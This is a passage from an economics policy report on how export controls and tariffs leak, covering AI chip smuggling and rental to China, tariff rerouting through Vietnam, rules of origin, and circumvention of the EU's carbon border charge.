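Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Training needs very fast connections between the chips in a data center, but the engineers can be far away, and they only have to deliver the data once. The engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives apparently avoided the delay by carrying the data with them.

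The leak is larger if rented chips are counted. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. This updates the view in the CNAS study, which Grunewald co-wrote. ChinaTalk's medians give a similar figure, 52 percent.

Some of what these studies count as Chinese production may have leaked too. CNAS cites reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, made between 2 and 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) for Huawei's Ascend processors, and says that TSMC is under investigation for this. Huawei's better processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies. Allowing for losses in assembly, CNAS calculates that Huawei could make 750,000 to 1.1 million of these processors. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, that is 580,000 to 860,000 H100-equivalents,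 about as much computing power as all the smuggled Nvidia chips. Huawei may not have turned all of the dies into working processors by the end of 2025, but a strict count would still treat a large part of China's "domestic" supply as leaked.

### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia long disputed that any chips were leaking. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that the biggest servers weigh nearly two tons and are easy to track. Quartz reported that the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress the same year that diversion was happening and called it "a fact."

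On December 1, 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in a written statement to two House committees that "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". But according to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks, Huang acknowledged under oath in a closed interview the same day that some Nvidia chips had reached China (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China*, 2026).

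By the time Jensen Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, his statement about Megaspeed had become "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that proof of diversion would not contradict the new wording. Huang then told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

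Huang denied having lied earlier. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because, he said, Megaspeed did not seem to want Nvidia's staff to look at some of the boxes during inspections. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he still maintains Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

His testimony is of very little help in estimating the amount, because he gave no figure. Sun's guilty plea in the Super Micro case had already established that people were conspiring to smuggle Nvidia's chips. Huang's evidence on Megaspeed also deserves some caution, because he had an undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives.

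The number of chips missing from Megaspeed remains in dispute. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia is right and none of the chips went to China, the simplified estimate at a 25 percent detection rate falls from 610,000 H100-equivalents to about 430,000.

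### What is known about 2026

The estimates from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thought smuggling might decline after the authorities broke up several large operations. The very high prices in Shenzhen show that demand has exceeded supply since then, but not whether supply rose or fell.

The newest figure is much higher than the earlier ones. On December 4, 2026, Nanos and colleagues wrote that, according to their data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Comparing this with the earlier figures requires converting electricity use into computing power. Grunewald says the servers in the Super Micro case would need over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI counts them as 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts is up to 2.1 million H100-equivalents. If most of the chips were H100s, which use nearly twice as much power for the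 same computing, the total would be about 1.2 million.

Even the lower number is almost double Epoch AI's median estimate for a year earlier. Either smuggling continued on a large scale in 2026, or the earlier estimates were too low, or both.

A report in *The Information*, which Grunewald summarizes, also suggests that the earlier estimates were too low. Two people who know a former Megaspeed executive said she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. That would be half the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate through 2025. But the claim comes from anonymous sources, and some of these chips may be the ones missing from Megaspeed.

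C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, counted more cautiously, including only chips that appeared explicitly in trade data and six months of government records. It concluded that its count "almost certainly" understated the true volume.

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the *South China Morning Post* in October, forecast that Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centers would rise from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The United States restricted those rentals a few weeks later, so the 2027 figure is probably too high, unless the companies find data centers that the rule does not cover.

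## How goods get round a tariff on their country of origin

Goods that escape a tariff leave better records than smuggled chips do. They pass openly through a third country and arrive at the club's border with papers, so researchers can look for them in shipping data, but it is hard to decide which of them are really Chinese. A tariff on one country's products needs a rule for deciding where goods come from, and companies get round the tariff either by lying about origin or by doing just enough work in the third country to satisfy the rule.

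### What makes a chair Vietnamese

A product's origin does not depend on its shipping route, its last port or its label, as the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) reminds importers. A chair that a Vietnamese carpenter makes from Vietnamese wood is Vietnamese. When several countries have contributed, customs authorities use one of three tests:

- Substantial transformation: US courts ask whether the work in the last country gave the product a new name, character or use.
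- Change of tariff heading: every traded product has a code in an international classification, the Harmonized System, and the first four digits are its heading. The finished product must have a different heading from the imported inputs.
- Minimum local value: the price minus the cost of imported materials must be at least a set share of the price, often 40 percent in Asian trade agreements.

US officials use the substantial transformation test to decide whether goods count as Chinese under the special tariffs on China. The other two tests are common in free trade agreements, but the United States has no such agreement with Vietnam.

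This table uses the example of a chair that leaves Vietnam at a price of $100. The dollar amounts are invented, and the last column is a rough guide because US customs officers decide case by case.

| What workers do in Vietnam | Value added there | New heading? | 40 percent local value? | Substantial transformation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a new label on a finished Chinese chair | $2 | No | No | No |
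| Screw together a Chinese kit | $10 | No | No | Probably not |
| Add legs, padding and covers to a Chinese frame | $35 | No | No | Arguable |
| Build the chair from Chinese boards and fabric | $50 | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Build it from Vietnamese wood and fabric | $90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chairs and chair parts share a heading, 9401, so a chair made from an imported frame fails the heading test however much work the factory does on the frame. A chair made from imported boards and fabric passes because those materials have other headings.

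Declaring the relabeled chair as Vietnamese is fraud, and everyone agrees that the chair in the last row is Vietnamese. The dispute is about the rows in between, for which US law has no formula. The White House objects that the standard comes from court decisions rather than a precise statute, which can lead officials to apply it inconsistently. It wants Congress to rewrite the standard and put it into law. It concedes that some of the imports it objects to comply with the letter of today's rules, though not their spirit. Arnold & Porter thinks the administration may be planning to change the rules.

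At current US rates, an importer saves about $37.50 in tariffs if a $100 chair counts as Vietnamese instead of Chinese. A company can therefore afford to spend up to that much per chair on otherwise unnecessary work in Vietnam, if the work changes the chair's origin. The more precise the rule for deciding origin, the easier it is to design a factory that does just enough to meet it. A vague rule makes this harder, but it also leaves honest manufacturers unsure what they owe.

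Companies can manipulate a minimum local value, although it looks more exact. Suppose the Chinese frame and other parts cost $65, so the local value is 35 percent and the chair fails. If a Chinese company owns the Vietnamese factory, it can charge the factory $59 for the same parts. The local value rises to 41 percent and the chair passes, although nobody has done any more work in Vietnam.

Solar panels show how a government can extend a tariff after companies move production out of the targeted country. US antidumping and anti-subsidy duties on Chinese solar cells and panels were well above 30 percent, according to the White House. Manufacturers moved later stages of production to Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, and US officials then found that some of them were circumventing the duties by using Chinese inputs. Such a finding extends the duties to products from the third country.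 Officials don't have to show that the panels are still Chinese, so even a company with a real factory there can end up paying the duty on Chinese panels.

### The same product, in and out

Iyoha and colleagues looked for rerouting in bills of lading, the documents that accompany shipments. Their data cover nearly all trade into and out of Vietnam from 2018 to 2021, and show each shipment's date, value, firm and eight-digit product code. For every product and quarter, they calculated

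L = min(X, M) / X

where X is the value of the product that Vietnam exported to the United States and M is the value of the same product that it imported from China. If Vietnam imported $3 million worth of Chinese chairs of some type and exported $10 million worth to the United States, at most 30 percent of the exports could have been those Chinese chairs. If it imported $12 million worth, all of the exports could have been.

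They made the same calculation for each province and each firm. The results differ enormously:

| Where the product enters and leaves | Share of Vietnam's US exports in 2021, early 2025 versions | Newest version | Newest version, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in Vietnam | 16.5% | 18.2% | $18.5 billion |
| The same province | 6.5% | 7.4% | $7.5 billion |
| The same firm | 1.7% | 1.8% | about $1.8 billion |

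The share falls because imports and exports of the same product are often unrelated. In 2021, for example, clothing manufacturers in Nam Dinh and Tay Ninh were the main users of a type of Chinese wool yarn. Most of Vietnam's exports of that type of yarn to the United States came from a Swiss-owned factory in another province, Lam Dong. This counts as rerouting in the national calculation but not in the provincial one.

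The firm-level calculation, by contrast, gives too low a figure because it leaves out goods that pass between local firms. US customs found in 2021 that the importer BGI Group had evaded duties on Chinese cabinets with the help of several firms, all in Long An province. Iyoha and colleagues therefore prefer the provincial figure.

They treat the firm-level figure as a lower bound on rerouting and the national figure as a rough upper bound. Both bounds apply only to goods that pass through Vietnam unchanged. Chair parts and chairs have different eight-digit codes, so all three figures miss chairs assembled in Vietnam from Chinese kits, even if those chairs are legally Chinese. The national figure also misses goods that reach Vietnam through another country. Because the formula compares values, it undercounts goods that leave Vietnam at a higher price than they entered.

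Even the lower bound may include some honest trade. Bills of lading show that a product came in and went out, but not what origin the importer declared to US customs. An importer who truthfully declared a chair as Chinese and paid the tariff would still be counted. A firm might also import some models for Vietnamese shops while exporting others it makes itself.

Malesky (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Commission*, reported that firms importing and exporting the same six-digit product accounted for 97 percent of Vietnam's exports of integrated circuits and 95 percent of its exports of computers. After the tariffs, these firms added workers and assets much faster than other firms, which is odd if they only change labels. Malesky suggested that the product codes might be too broad to reveal real manufacturing, that relabeling might cost more than it seems to,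 or that its profits might be paying for other business. The later switch to eight-digit codes partly addressed the problem of broad codes. A refrigerator manufacturer that imports Chinese condensers and exports display cases looks like a rerouter at four digits but not at six or eight.

However, the firms flagged in the eight-digit data export about $10,000 more to the United States per worker than other firms in the same industries, as one would expect if some of their exports need little labor. Rerouting is also more common for products with higher US tariffs on China, and in industries that are harder to move because they need a lot of fixed capital.

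### How much rerouting the tariffs caused

Some of this trade existed before the tariffs. To isolate the tariffs' effect, Iyoha and colleagues compared Chinese products with the same products from other countries, before and after the United States announced the tariffs in 2018 and 2019. If Vietnam had simply become a busier trading hub, more Thai or Korean chairs should have passed through it to the United States too.

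The average tariff increase on Chinese products was about 12.5 percentage points. In the newest version of the study, this raised the provincial measure of rerouting by 1.74 percentage points, about 14 percent more than the average product's share in 2018. The estimates have changed a lot between versions:

| Increase in rerouting for the average tariff increase, in percentage points | Anywhere in Vietnam | Same province | Same firm |
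|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 summary | 5.9 | | 0.22 |
| April 2025 version | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Newest version | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The first row comes from Iyoha and colleagues' summary of their research, and the second from the abstract of their April 2025 paper. That paper's nontechnical summary gives slightly higher figures. Between the first version and the newest, the national estimate fell by more than half, while the firm-level estimate more than quadrupled. The shares of exports in the previous table barely changed. The estimates of how much rerouting occurred are therefore more robust than those of how much rerouting the tariffs caused.

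The newest provincial result implies that each point of tariff increases the rerouted share by 0.14 percentage points. If that rate held for today's 37.5-point gap between tariffs on Chinese and Vietnamese goods, the tariffs would add about 5 percentage points to the rerouted share. The rate may not hold, since Fisman and Wei found that evasion in China rose steeply at high tax rates.

Newly established firms accounted for 92 percent of the firm-level increase in rerouting. Chinese-owned firms contributed 0.57 points of the 0.97 percentage point increase, Vietnamese-owned firms 0.27, and Hong Kong-owned firms 0.22. Rerouting by Korean-owned firms fell by 0.42 points. Many of these Korean-owned firms, including Samsung, had moved production to Vietnam before the trade war and could expand it there.

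In April 2025, Iyoha and colleagues concluded from this pattern that tariffs based on origin are a clumsy way to target Chinese companies, and that sanctions on particular firms or duties based on ownership would probably work better. The newest version of their paper no longer recommends this and says only that the pattern could help officials decide where to enforce the rules.

An ownership duty would remove one attraction of Vietnam, because a Chinese company would owe the same tariff wherever it put its factory. But it would not apply to Vietnamese-owned rerouters, the second-largest source of the increase. It would also give companies a reason to hide their owners, so customs officers might have to trace ownership through shell companies, as sellers of AI chips already do. And because the duty treats a Chinese company that employs a thousand people in Vietnam like one that only relabels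 goods there, it makes sense only if a club's aim is to hurt Chinese companies and not to move production out of China.

### Relabeling first, factories later

Companies can relabel goods within weeks, while building a factory takes longer and pays off only if the tariff lasts. In *Just passing through?*, Zou and Gong (2026) found that relabeling came before factory building in Vietnam. They used 52 million records from 2018 and 2019, including sales between firms inside Vietnam, and followed 1,360 firms that were already exporting to the United States in 2017.

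A firm's exposure is the tariff its exports would have faced if they had come from China. Firms with high exposure stood to gain most because their Chinese competitors faced the highest tariffs. The table shows how much more trade a firm at the 75th percentile of exposure had than one at the 25th, relative to the quarter before the tariffs took effect.

| | July–September 2018 | July–September 2019 |
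|---|---|---|
| Transshipment: finished goods from China | +29% | +43% |
| Transshipment: finished goods to the US | +35% | +75% |
| Processing: Chinese materials and parts | no clear effect | +66% |
| Processing: finished goods to the US | no clear effect | +98% |

Transshipment increased as soon as the first tariffs on Chinese goods took effect. Processing increased only after May 2019, when the United States raised the tariff on its longest list of Chinese products from 10 to 25 percent. Zou and Gong think this persuaded companies that the tariffs would last. They found the increase in consumer goods but no significant change in capital goods such as machinery, which Vietnam had less capacity to make.

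If they are right, companies may mostly relabel goods when they expect a tariff to be temporary, but also move factories when it is permanent. A club that wants production to leave the outsider would then do better with a penalty it can commit to for years.

Iyoha and colleagues found a slower response than Zou and Gong did, with rerouting rising steadily only three to seven quarters after a tariff announcement. Their samples may explain the difference, since Zou and Gong followed firms that already had American customers and could start rerouting at once, whereas Iyoha and colleagues included the new firms that did most of the rerouting.

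Zou and Gong's definition of transshipment is also looser. They count a firm as transshipping if it imports finished Chinese goods and exports finished goods to the United States in the same two-digit category, without importing any Chinese materials or parts in that category. Category 85 covers electrical equipment from toasters to telephones, so a firm that imports Chinese toasters and exports telephones it made itself would count. Zou and Gong call their figures a conservative lower bound, which seems too confident given how much Iyoha and colleagues' estimates rose when they used broader codes.

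The large effects in the summer of 2019 also call for caution, because some shipping records may be missing. The number of active firms in the sample dropped from 880 to 616 in that quarter, then recovered to 834 in the next.

Zou and Gong found that, after the tariffs began, high-exposure firms bought on average 48 percent more materials and parts inside Vietnam than low-exposure firms did. Many of the suppliers had imported their own materials from China, so the increase did not all come from Vietnamese production. The June 2026 version of the paper said Chinese content made up over half of the increase in local purchases. The August version changed this to "a substantial share".

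The softer wording is better. In the June version, local purchases rise by 308 percent at the 2019 peak, and the Chinese content in them rises by 158 percent. If a firm had bought $100 worth of local parts with $50 of Chinese content, roughly the average ratio at the time, its purchases would rise by $308 and the Chinese content by $79. Chinese content would then make up about a quarter of the increase, not the half that comparing the two percentages might suggest.

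### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

US tariffs on China are now much higher than in 2019, and they exceed US tariffs on other countries by a wider margin. No study as detailed as the two on Vietnam covers this period yet. The closest is a US Commerce Department estimate that the White House published in August 2026.

The department applied a version of Iyoha and colleagues' provincial measure to Mexico, India and Vietnam. On this measure, $67 billion of Chinese goods reached the United States through the three countries in 2025. The White House does not say how much went through each.

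This standard is the middle of Iyoha and colleagues' three measures and has the same weaknesses, although the White House calls it strict and describes the flows as illegal. Coincidental matches may be especially common in Mexico, whose factories trade heavily with both China and the United States.

Two other estimates that the White House collected are in the same range:

- The White House Council of Economic Advisers looked for products in which China lost US market share while a third country both bought more from China and sold more to the United States. Its range for 2025 is $34 billion to $90 billion. The low end counts only the third country's gain in market share since the tariffs began, and the high end can include trade that existed before them.
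- Exiger, a supply-chain analysis firm, identified $51 billion worth of suspicious imports between February 2025 and February 2026. It looked for products that entered and left one of 27 countries within 90 days at a similar value. The White House uses $75 billion, which is halfway between this figure and Exiger's guess of about $100 billion for the true total.

The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 covered about $370 billion worth of Chinese goods, according to the White House. $67 billion is 18 percent of that, and the Council's range is 9 to 24 percent. These percentages roughly measure the share of penalized trade that escapes the tariffs. Without tariffs, the United States would probably buy more from China today than it did in 2018, which would make the true shares smaller. But counting illegal assembly and routes through other countries, which the $67 billion leaves out, would make them larger.

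The Commerce Department puts the lost tariff revenue at $28 billion, which assumes that Americans would have bought all $67 billion worth of goods even with an extra 42 percent tariff. Many would have bought less, or bought from other suppliers.

The White House's historical argument is weaker than its estimates. The White House plots China's falling share of US imports against the rising share of more than 40 suspect countries, and says the match is too close to be chance. But those countries include Canada, Mexico, Japan, South Korea, India and the whole European Union, and together they supply most of what the United States does not buy from China. Import shares add up to 100 percent, so when China's share falls, theirs has to rise, with or without fraud. Ajay Srivastava, a former Indian trade official, argues more broadly in *Why the White House’s China Transshipment Claims Look Like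 a Red Herring* (2026) that the report makes big allegations on little evidence.

Importers can also evade a tariff by understating prices. A 50 percent tariff on a $100 chair comes to only $30 if the importer declares a value of $60. Underpricing could help explain the $112 billion gap that Fortune (2026) reports between the value of goods China recorded shipping to the United States and the value US customs recorded arriving from China. Rerouting can't explain the gap if the exporter tells Chinese customs that the goods are going to Vietnam, because those goods never appear in China's figure for the United States. When a manufacturer sells to a related middleman, who then sells to an American buyer, the importer can sometimes lawfully declare the lower price from the first sale.

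### Two readings of Vietnam's surplus

Vietnam ran a $140 billion goods surplus with the United States in the first ten months of 2026, according to Ganglani. The White House sees surpluses like this as largely China's exports under another name. Marc Knapper, the former US ambassador, says that only a "very small percentage" of Vietnam's exports are illegally transshipped, and that the surplus grew because Americans want Vietnamese products. They disagree partly because the White House defines transshipment much more broadly than he does.

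The surplus can't settle the question, because trade statistics count the full price of a Vietnamese chair even if most of the money goes to a fabric mill in China. The evidence for the White House's reading is that Vietnam's imports from China rose by more than $40 billion in 2025, while its exports to the United States rose by about $34 billion.

Roland Rajah disputes that rerouting explains Vietnam's export growth in *Vietnam is Winning the Trade Wars* (2026), an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Vietnam's exports to the rest of the world also rose by about $34 billion in 2025, and a company selling goods in Europe has no reason to reroute them through Vietnam to avoid a US tariff. Relabeling goods would not create many industrial jobs either, yet Vietnam added 265,000 that year and its manufacturing output grew by 10 percent.

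Rajah also argues that Vietnam's own contribution to its exports did not shrink. Imports from China grew by almost 30 percent, but total imports grew by 19 percent, only slightly faster than total exports at 17 percent. He concludes that Chinese parts mostly replaced parts from elsewhere, notably South Korea.

That argument is weaker than the evidence on jobs. Some imports are for Vietnam's own use, and domestic demand grew by only 8 percent. If 30 percent of imports were for domestic use and grew at that rate, the other 70 percent must have grown by about 24 percent, much faster than exports, and Vietnam's share of each export dollar would have fallen. But companies building new factories import a lot of machinery, which would make imports for domestic use grow faster than domestic demand.

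The case for real growth is stronger for the earlier trade war. The International Monetary Fund working paper *Demystifying Trade Patterns In A Fragmenting World* (Schulze and Xin, 2025) distinguishes countries that replace Chinese goods with more of their own from countries that pass Chinese goods on. Rajah reports that it found mostly replacement in Vietnam. The World Bank paper *Foreign Demand Shocks and Domestic Value Added* (Agarwal, Barattieri and Mattoo, 2026) finds that the domestic value added in Vietnam's exports has risen substantially since 2018, after a long decline.

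Iyoha and colleagues' breakdown shows how both readings can be partly right. Of every $100 that Vietnam added to its annual exports to the United States between 2018 and 2021, China kept about $29 through rerouted goods and parts. Another $31 was parts from other countries, and $40 was Vietnamese work and materials. China's true share is probably higher, because the method counts as foreign only what exporters import themselves. Chinese fabric that a chair factory buys from a Vietnamese wholesaler counts as Vietnamese. If a quarter of the $40 was actually such Chinese content, China kept about $39.

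A loss of $60 to $70 on every $100 of sales that moves to Vietnam would still be a substantial penalty on China for staying outside the club, though smaller than the loss of the whole sale. Of the $30 to $40 that China kept, only about $9 came from rerouting that better customs inspections could stop. The rest came from parts that Vietnamese factories may lawfully use.

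## Whether one rule for all outsiders would close the leaks

Exporters send Chinese goods through Vietnam because the United States taxes Vietnamese goods less. Smugglers sent AI chips through Malaysia because American companies could sell to most Malaysian buyers without a license. Both leaks depend on the penalized country having neighbors that face a lighter penalty or none. If a club of countries penalized every nonmember equally, exporters and smugglers would gain nothing by going through another nonmember, and most of the remaining leaks would run through the club's own members.

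### The same tariff on every outsider

Suppose every club member charges a 5 percent tariff on everything from nonmembers, as in Nordhaus's model, and China and Vietnam are both outside. The tariff on a $100 Chinese chair is $5 whether it comes directly or through Vietnam. The tariff saving in the deflection inequality, t₁ − t₂, is zero, so a detour saves money only if it makes shipping cheaper, in which case exporters would take it even without the tariff. Moving the factory to Vietnam saves no tariff either. Customs officers only need to know whether a chair comes from a member, so they no longer have to decide whether one with a Chinese frame and Vietnamese legs is Chinese or Vietnamese.

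Applying one rule to all outsiders would remove the motive for most of the rerouting that researchers have measured, including the $67 billion in Chinese goods that the US Commerce Department traced through Mexico, India and Vietnam in 2025.

An exporter could still avoid the tariff by passing goods off as a member's. Say Japan and the United States are both members. Countries generally don't tax goods that only pass through their ports, so an exporter could ship a Chinese chair to Japan, have it relabeled as Japanese, and send it on to the United States without paying the $5. But whoever changes the label now has to do it in a member country.

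The exporter could also ship parts to Japan and finish the chair there. If the parts cost $65, the exporter owes a $3.25 tariff when they arrive, so it saves only $1.75, and Japanese workers and suppliers earn the other $35 of the chair's price. The saving is larger if Japan waives tariffs on parts that its factories turn into exports, as many countries do. The parts then enter Japan duty-free and the finished chair enters the United States as a Japanese product, so nobody pays the club's tariff.

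The EU has had to consider this problem for its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain foreign goods. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) prepares for Norway and Iceland to apply the mechanism too. If an EU factory processed foreign materials under such a waiver and sent the product to either country, the importer there would owe the carbon charge.

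Exporters could also ship through the member with the weakest customs service. Suppose one member collects 95 percent of the tariff due and another collects only 60 percent. With a 5 percent tariff, exporters pay 4.75 percent on average in the first country and 3 percent in the second. Shipping through the second saves money if it adds less than 1.75 percent to the cost and the goods can then move freely around the club. With a 50 percent tariff, the gap would be 17.5 points, enough to pay for a long detour. A low rate therefore discourages these detours as well as false labelling.

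### How unequal rates come back

A uniform penalty would not remove the differences between existing tariffs. If the United States added 5 points to its present tariffs on Chinese and Vietnamese goods, the club would collect its 5 percent, but an exporter would still save 37.5 points by declaring a Chinese chair as Vietnamese.

Differences between members' ordinary tariffs would bring back trade deflection. If Japan charged 2 percent on chairs and the United States 12 percent, an exporter could pay everything due in Japan, pass the chair off as Japanese in the United States, and save 10 points. The club would then need detailed rules of origin, which fill hundreds of pages in modern trade agreements, according to the economics site VoxEU. Members could avoid most of that by adopting a single set of outside tariffs, as the EU has, but that is a much bigger commitment than a shared penalty.

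Exemptions create new gaps. A club might reasonably exempt the poorest countries, but a Chinese exporter could then avoid the whole tariff by routing goods through Cambodia and labeling them Cambodian. The saving may not cover the cost of the detour if the tariff is 5 percent, but it probably would at 10 percent.

CBAM exempts small importers instead of poor countries. Most companies that import no more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year owe nothing. The European Commission estimates that this exempts around 182,000 importers from the current mechanism, and it expects the limit to keep over 99 percent of emissions covered even after the charge extends to more products. Under the EU's October 2025 amendment, the limit applies to everything a company imports, including goods that a customs agent declares for it, so an importer can't avoid the charge by using several agents. It might still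 do so by splitting its imports among several companies. If steel carries 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne and the carbon price is $80, each shell company that imports 49 tonnes avoids $7,840 a year once the charge applies in full.

Phase-ins also leave temporary gaps. If a country joins the club and raises its tariff over five years, outsiders have a reason to route goods through it until the last year. Under CBAM, an importer already owes the charge on foreign steel but generally not on a machine made abroad from the same steel. On December 1, 2026, EU negotiators agreed to add 417 such products from the start of 2028, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). This would raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion.

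A product qualifies only if carbon costs make up at least 5 percent of its total cost, imports make up at least 10 percent of the EU market, and its production emits at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The cost test sensibly leaves out goods on which avoiding the charge would save little. The import test is riskier, since a product that few companies import today could become a popular import because it escapes the charge.

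### Clean steel for the club, dirty steel for everyone else

CBAM applies the same rule to most outsiders, but the charge depends on how much carbon a factory emits. Two tons of identical steel from the same country can therefore face very different charges. Companies can exploit this by sending their cleanest existing output to the market that charges for carbon and their dirtiest output elsewhere, a practice economists call resource shuffling.

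Take a steel maker outside the club with two plants, each producing 1 million tons a year. The clean plant emits 0.5 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of steel and the dirty one emits 2 tons. The club charges $80 per ton of carbon dioxide. If the company ships equal amounts from both plants, its exports to the club average 1.25 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of steel. If it shuffles, it fills the club's orders from the clean plant first:

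| Steel sold to the club | Charge with equal shares | Charge with shuffling | Saving | Company's total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tons | $100 million | $40 million | 60% | 2.5 million tons |
| 1.5 million tons | $150 million | $120 million | 20% | 2.5 million tons |
| 2 million tons | $200 million | $200 million | 0 | 2.5 million tons |

In the first row, the company avoids 60 percent of the charge without cutting any emissions. It doesn't need to lie, because the steel it sends to the club is clean.

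The condition for this to pay resembles the one for trade deflection. Let p be the carbon price, and let e_d and e_c be the emissions per ton of steel from the dirty and clean plants. Swapping a ton of dirty steel for a ton of clean steel pays when

p(e_d − e_c) > the extra freight for both tons

Here the left side is $80 × 1.5, or $120. A higher carbon price makes shuffling more attractive, just as a higher tariff makes a detour more attractive.

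The table also shows that shuffling gets harder as the club buys more of the company's steel. Once the clean plant is fully booked, any further sale has to come from the dirty one, so the company has a reason to build more clean capacity. If a small club buys from countries with plenty of clean steel, the charge may do little except change who gets the clean steel.

A flat tariff like Nordhaus's avoids the problem. If steel costs $700 a ton, a 5 percent tariff is $35 a ton for either plant, so the company gains nothing by swapping one plant's steel for the other's. But a flat tariff also gives the company no reason to clean up its dirty plant, unless its government joins the club.

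### What the EU counts as circumvention

*Regulation (EU) 2023/956 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which created CBAM, defines circumvention as a change in the pattern of trade that has no sufficient economic justification other than avoiding the mechanism's obligations. One example is slightly modifying a product to move it to a customs code that CBAM does not cover.

That definition fits resource shuffling poorly. A steel maker could say it sends clean steel to Europe because European customers pay more for it. That is an ordinary commercial reason, even if they pay more because of the carbon charge.

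National authorities, customs services and companies complained during the trial period, from October 2023 to the end of 2025, that the safeguards were too weak. The European Commission responded with proposals against several ways of reducing the charge:

| Way of reducing the charge | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| Declare that steel from a dirty plant came from a clean one | Officials may demand evidence of which plant made the goods, and when |
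| Send clean goods to the EU and dirty ones elsewhere | If a product from a particular country looks risky, importers must show that no abuse has occurred before they can use the plant's own emissions figures |
| Arrange the supply chain so that a lower default value applies | The EU adds this to its list of circumvention practices |
| Make goods from factory offcuts, which count as having zero emissions | The emissions from making the offcuts count too |

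Default values are standard emissions figures that importers can use when they don't have verified figures from the plant. If these values differ between countries, a high-emissions producer has a reason to route its goods through a country with a lower default, just as exporters have a reason to label goods Vietnamese to get a lower tariff rate.

The response to false declarations should help, because production records can show whether a declaration is true. It does nothing about shuffling, since the clean plant really did make the steel. To address shuffling, the European Commission relies on a new category of "abusive practices", which "unduly" avoid the charge and weaken CBAM's protection against production moving to places with looser climate rules. The Commission mentions countries that redirect their low-emission goods to the EU without trying to clean up the rest of their production.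 But the proposal does not specify what evidence would show that a seller had a proper reason for sending clean steel to Europe. The Commission would have to work that out for each product within three months of finding a high risk of abuse.

A blunter remedy would be to charge all steel from a country at the national average. In the example, the company would pay $100 million on its first million tons whichever plant they came from, so shuffling would save nothing. But the clean plant would get no credit for being clean, and CBAM is supposed to encourage foreign producers to cut emissions.

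Most of these responses were not yet law in early December 2026. The provisional deal gives the European Commission ways to tighten enforcement against abusive practices, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026), but the European Parliament and the member governments must still formally adopt it. Importers have owed the charge since January 2026, but their first annual declarations are not due until September 30, 2027, so it is too early to measure how much of the charge they avoid.

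The deal also allows temporary exemptions if CBAM harms the EU's internal market in serious and unforeseen circumstances. *CBAM extension to downstream products* (Delivorias, 2026) reports that groups representing investors in clean steel, hydrogen, ammonia and fertilizer had asked the EU to drop this provision from the proposal because it could undermine confidence. Their concern is reasonable because a clean plant takes years to pay for itself, while a company can start shuffling with its next shipment and stop if the charge disappears.

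### Denying chips to every outsider

If a club denied chips to every nonmember, smugglers could not ship them first to a permitted country outside the club, as Malaysia was until November 2026. The first trip out of the club would be illegal, and customs officers could stop it at the club's border. Resellers would have to buy the servers inside a member state and hide them on the way out.

Some smugglers already seem to work this way, including those in the Houston case, who allegedly disguised Nvidia's chips in an American warehouse. A front buyer's large order would also look normal in a member country, because member countries would have most of the world's AI chips.

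Moving the smugglers into the club makes them easier to punish. At November's prices, smuggling a B300 server stops being profitable when the chance of seizure reaches 75 percent. A fine equal to the selling price would halve that threshold to 37.5 percent, and prosecutors are much more likely to collect the fine from someone in Texas than from someone in Shenzhen. The club would still have to catch more than one server in three, and prices would probably rise as the supply shrank, which would raise the threshold.

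Data centers in Malaysia would also have no newly purchased chips to rent out, so Chinese companies would have to look for computing power to rent in member states, where officials can order a provider to cut them off. The club would still have to restrict such use, which the United States does not yet do for Chinese-owned data centers on its soil.

US policy has moved some way toward uniform denial. The license requirement that BIS extended to Malaysia and four other countries in November also covers transfers within those countries, according to Morrison Foerster, so a front buyer in Malaysia can't freely resell to a neighbor. But adding countries one at a time lets smugglers move to the next one. The exception for buyers with an American parent company, which requires sellers to report the transactions, also gives smugglers a reason to pose as American subsidiaries. And BIS can still approve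 sales by granting licenses.

### The cost of more outsiders

A single rule for all nonmembers would penalize countries that members may have no quarrel with. After the November rule, Singapore's government called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies that used their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, adds that the government was discussing the details with US authorities. Singapore now faces a restriction intended to keep chips from China, although it had been prosecuting alleged server fraud since early 2025.

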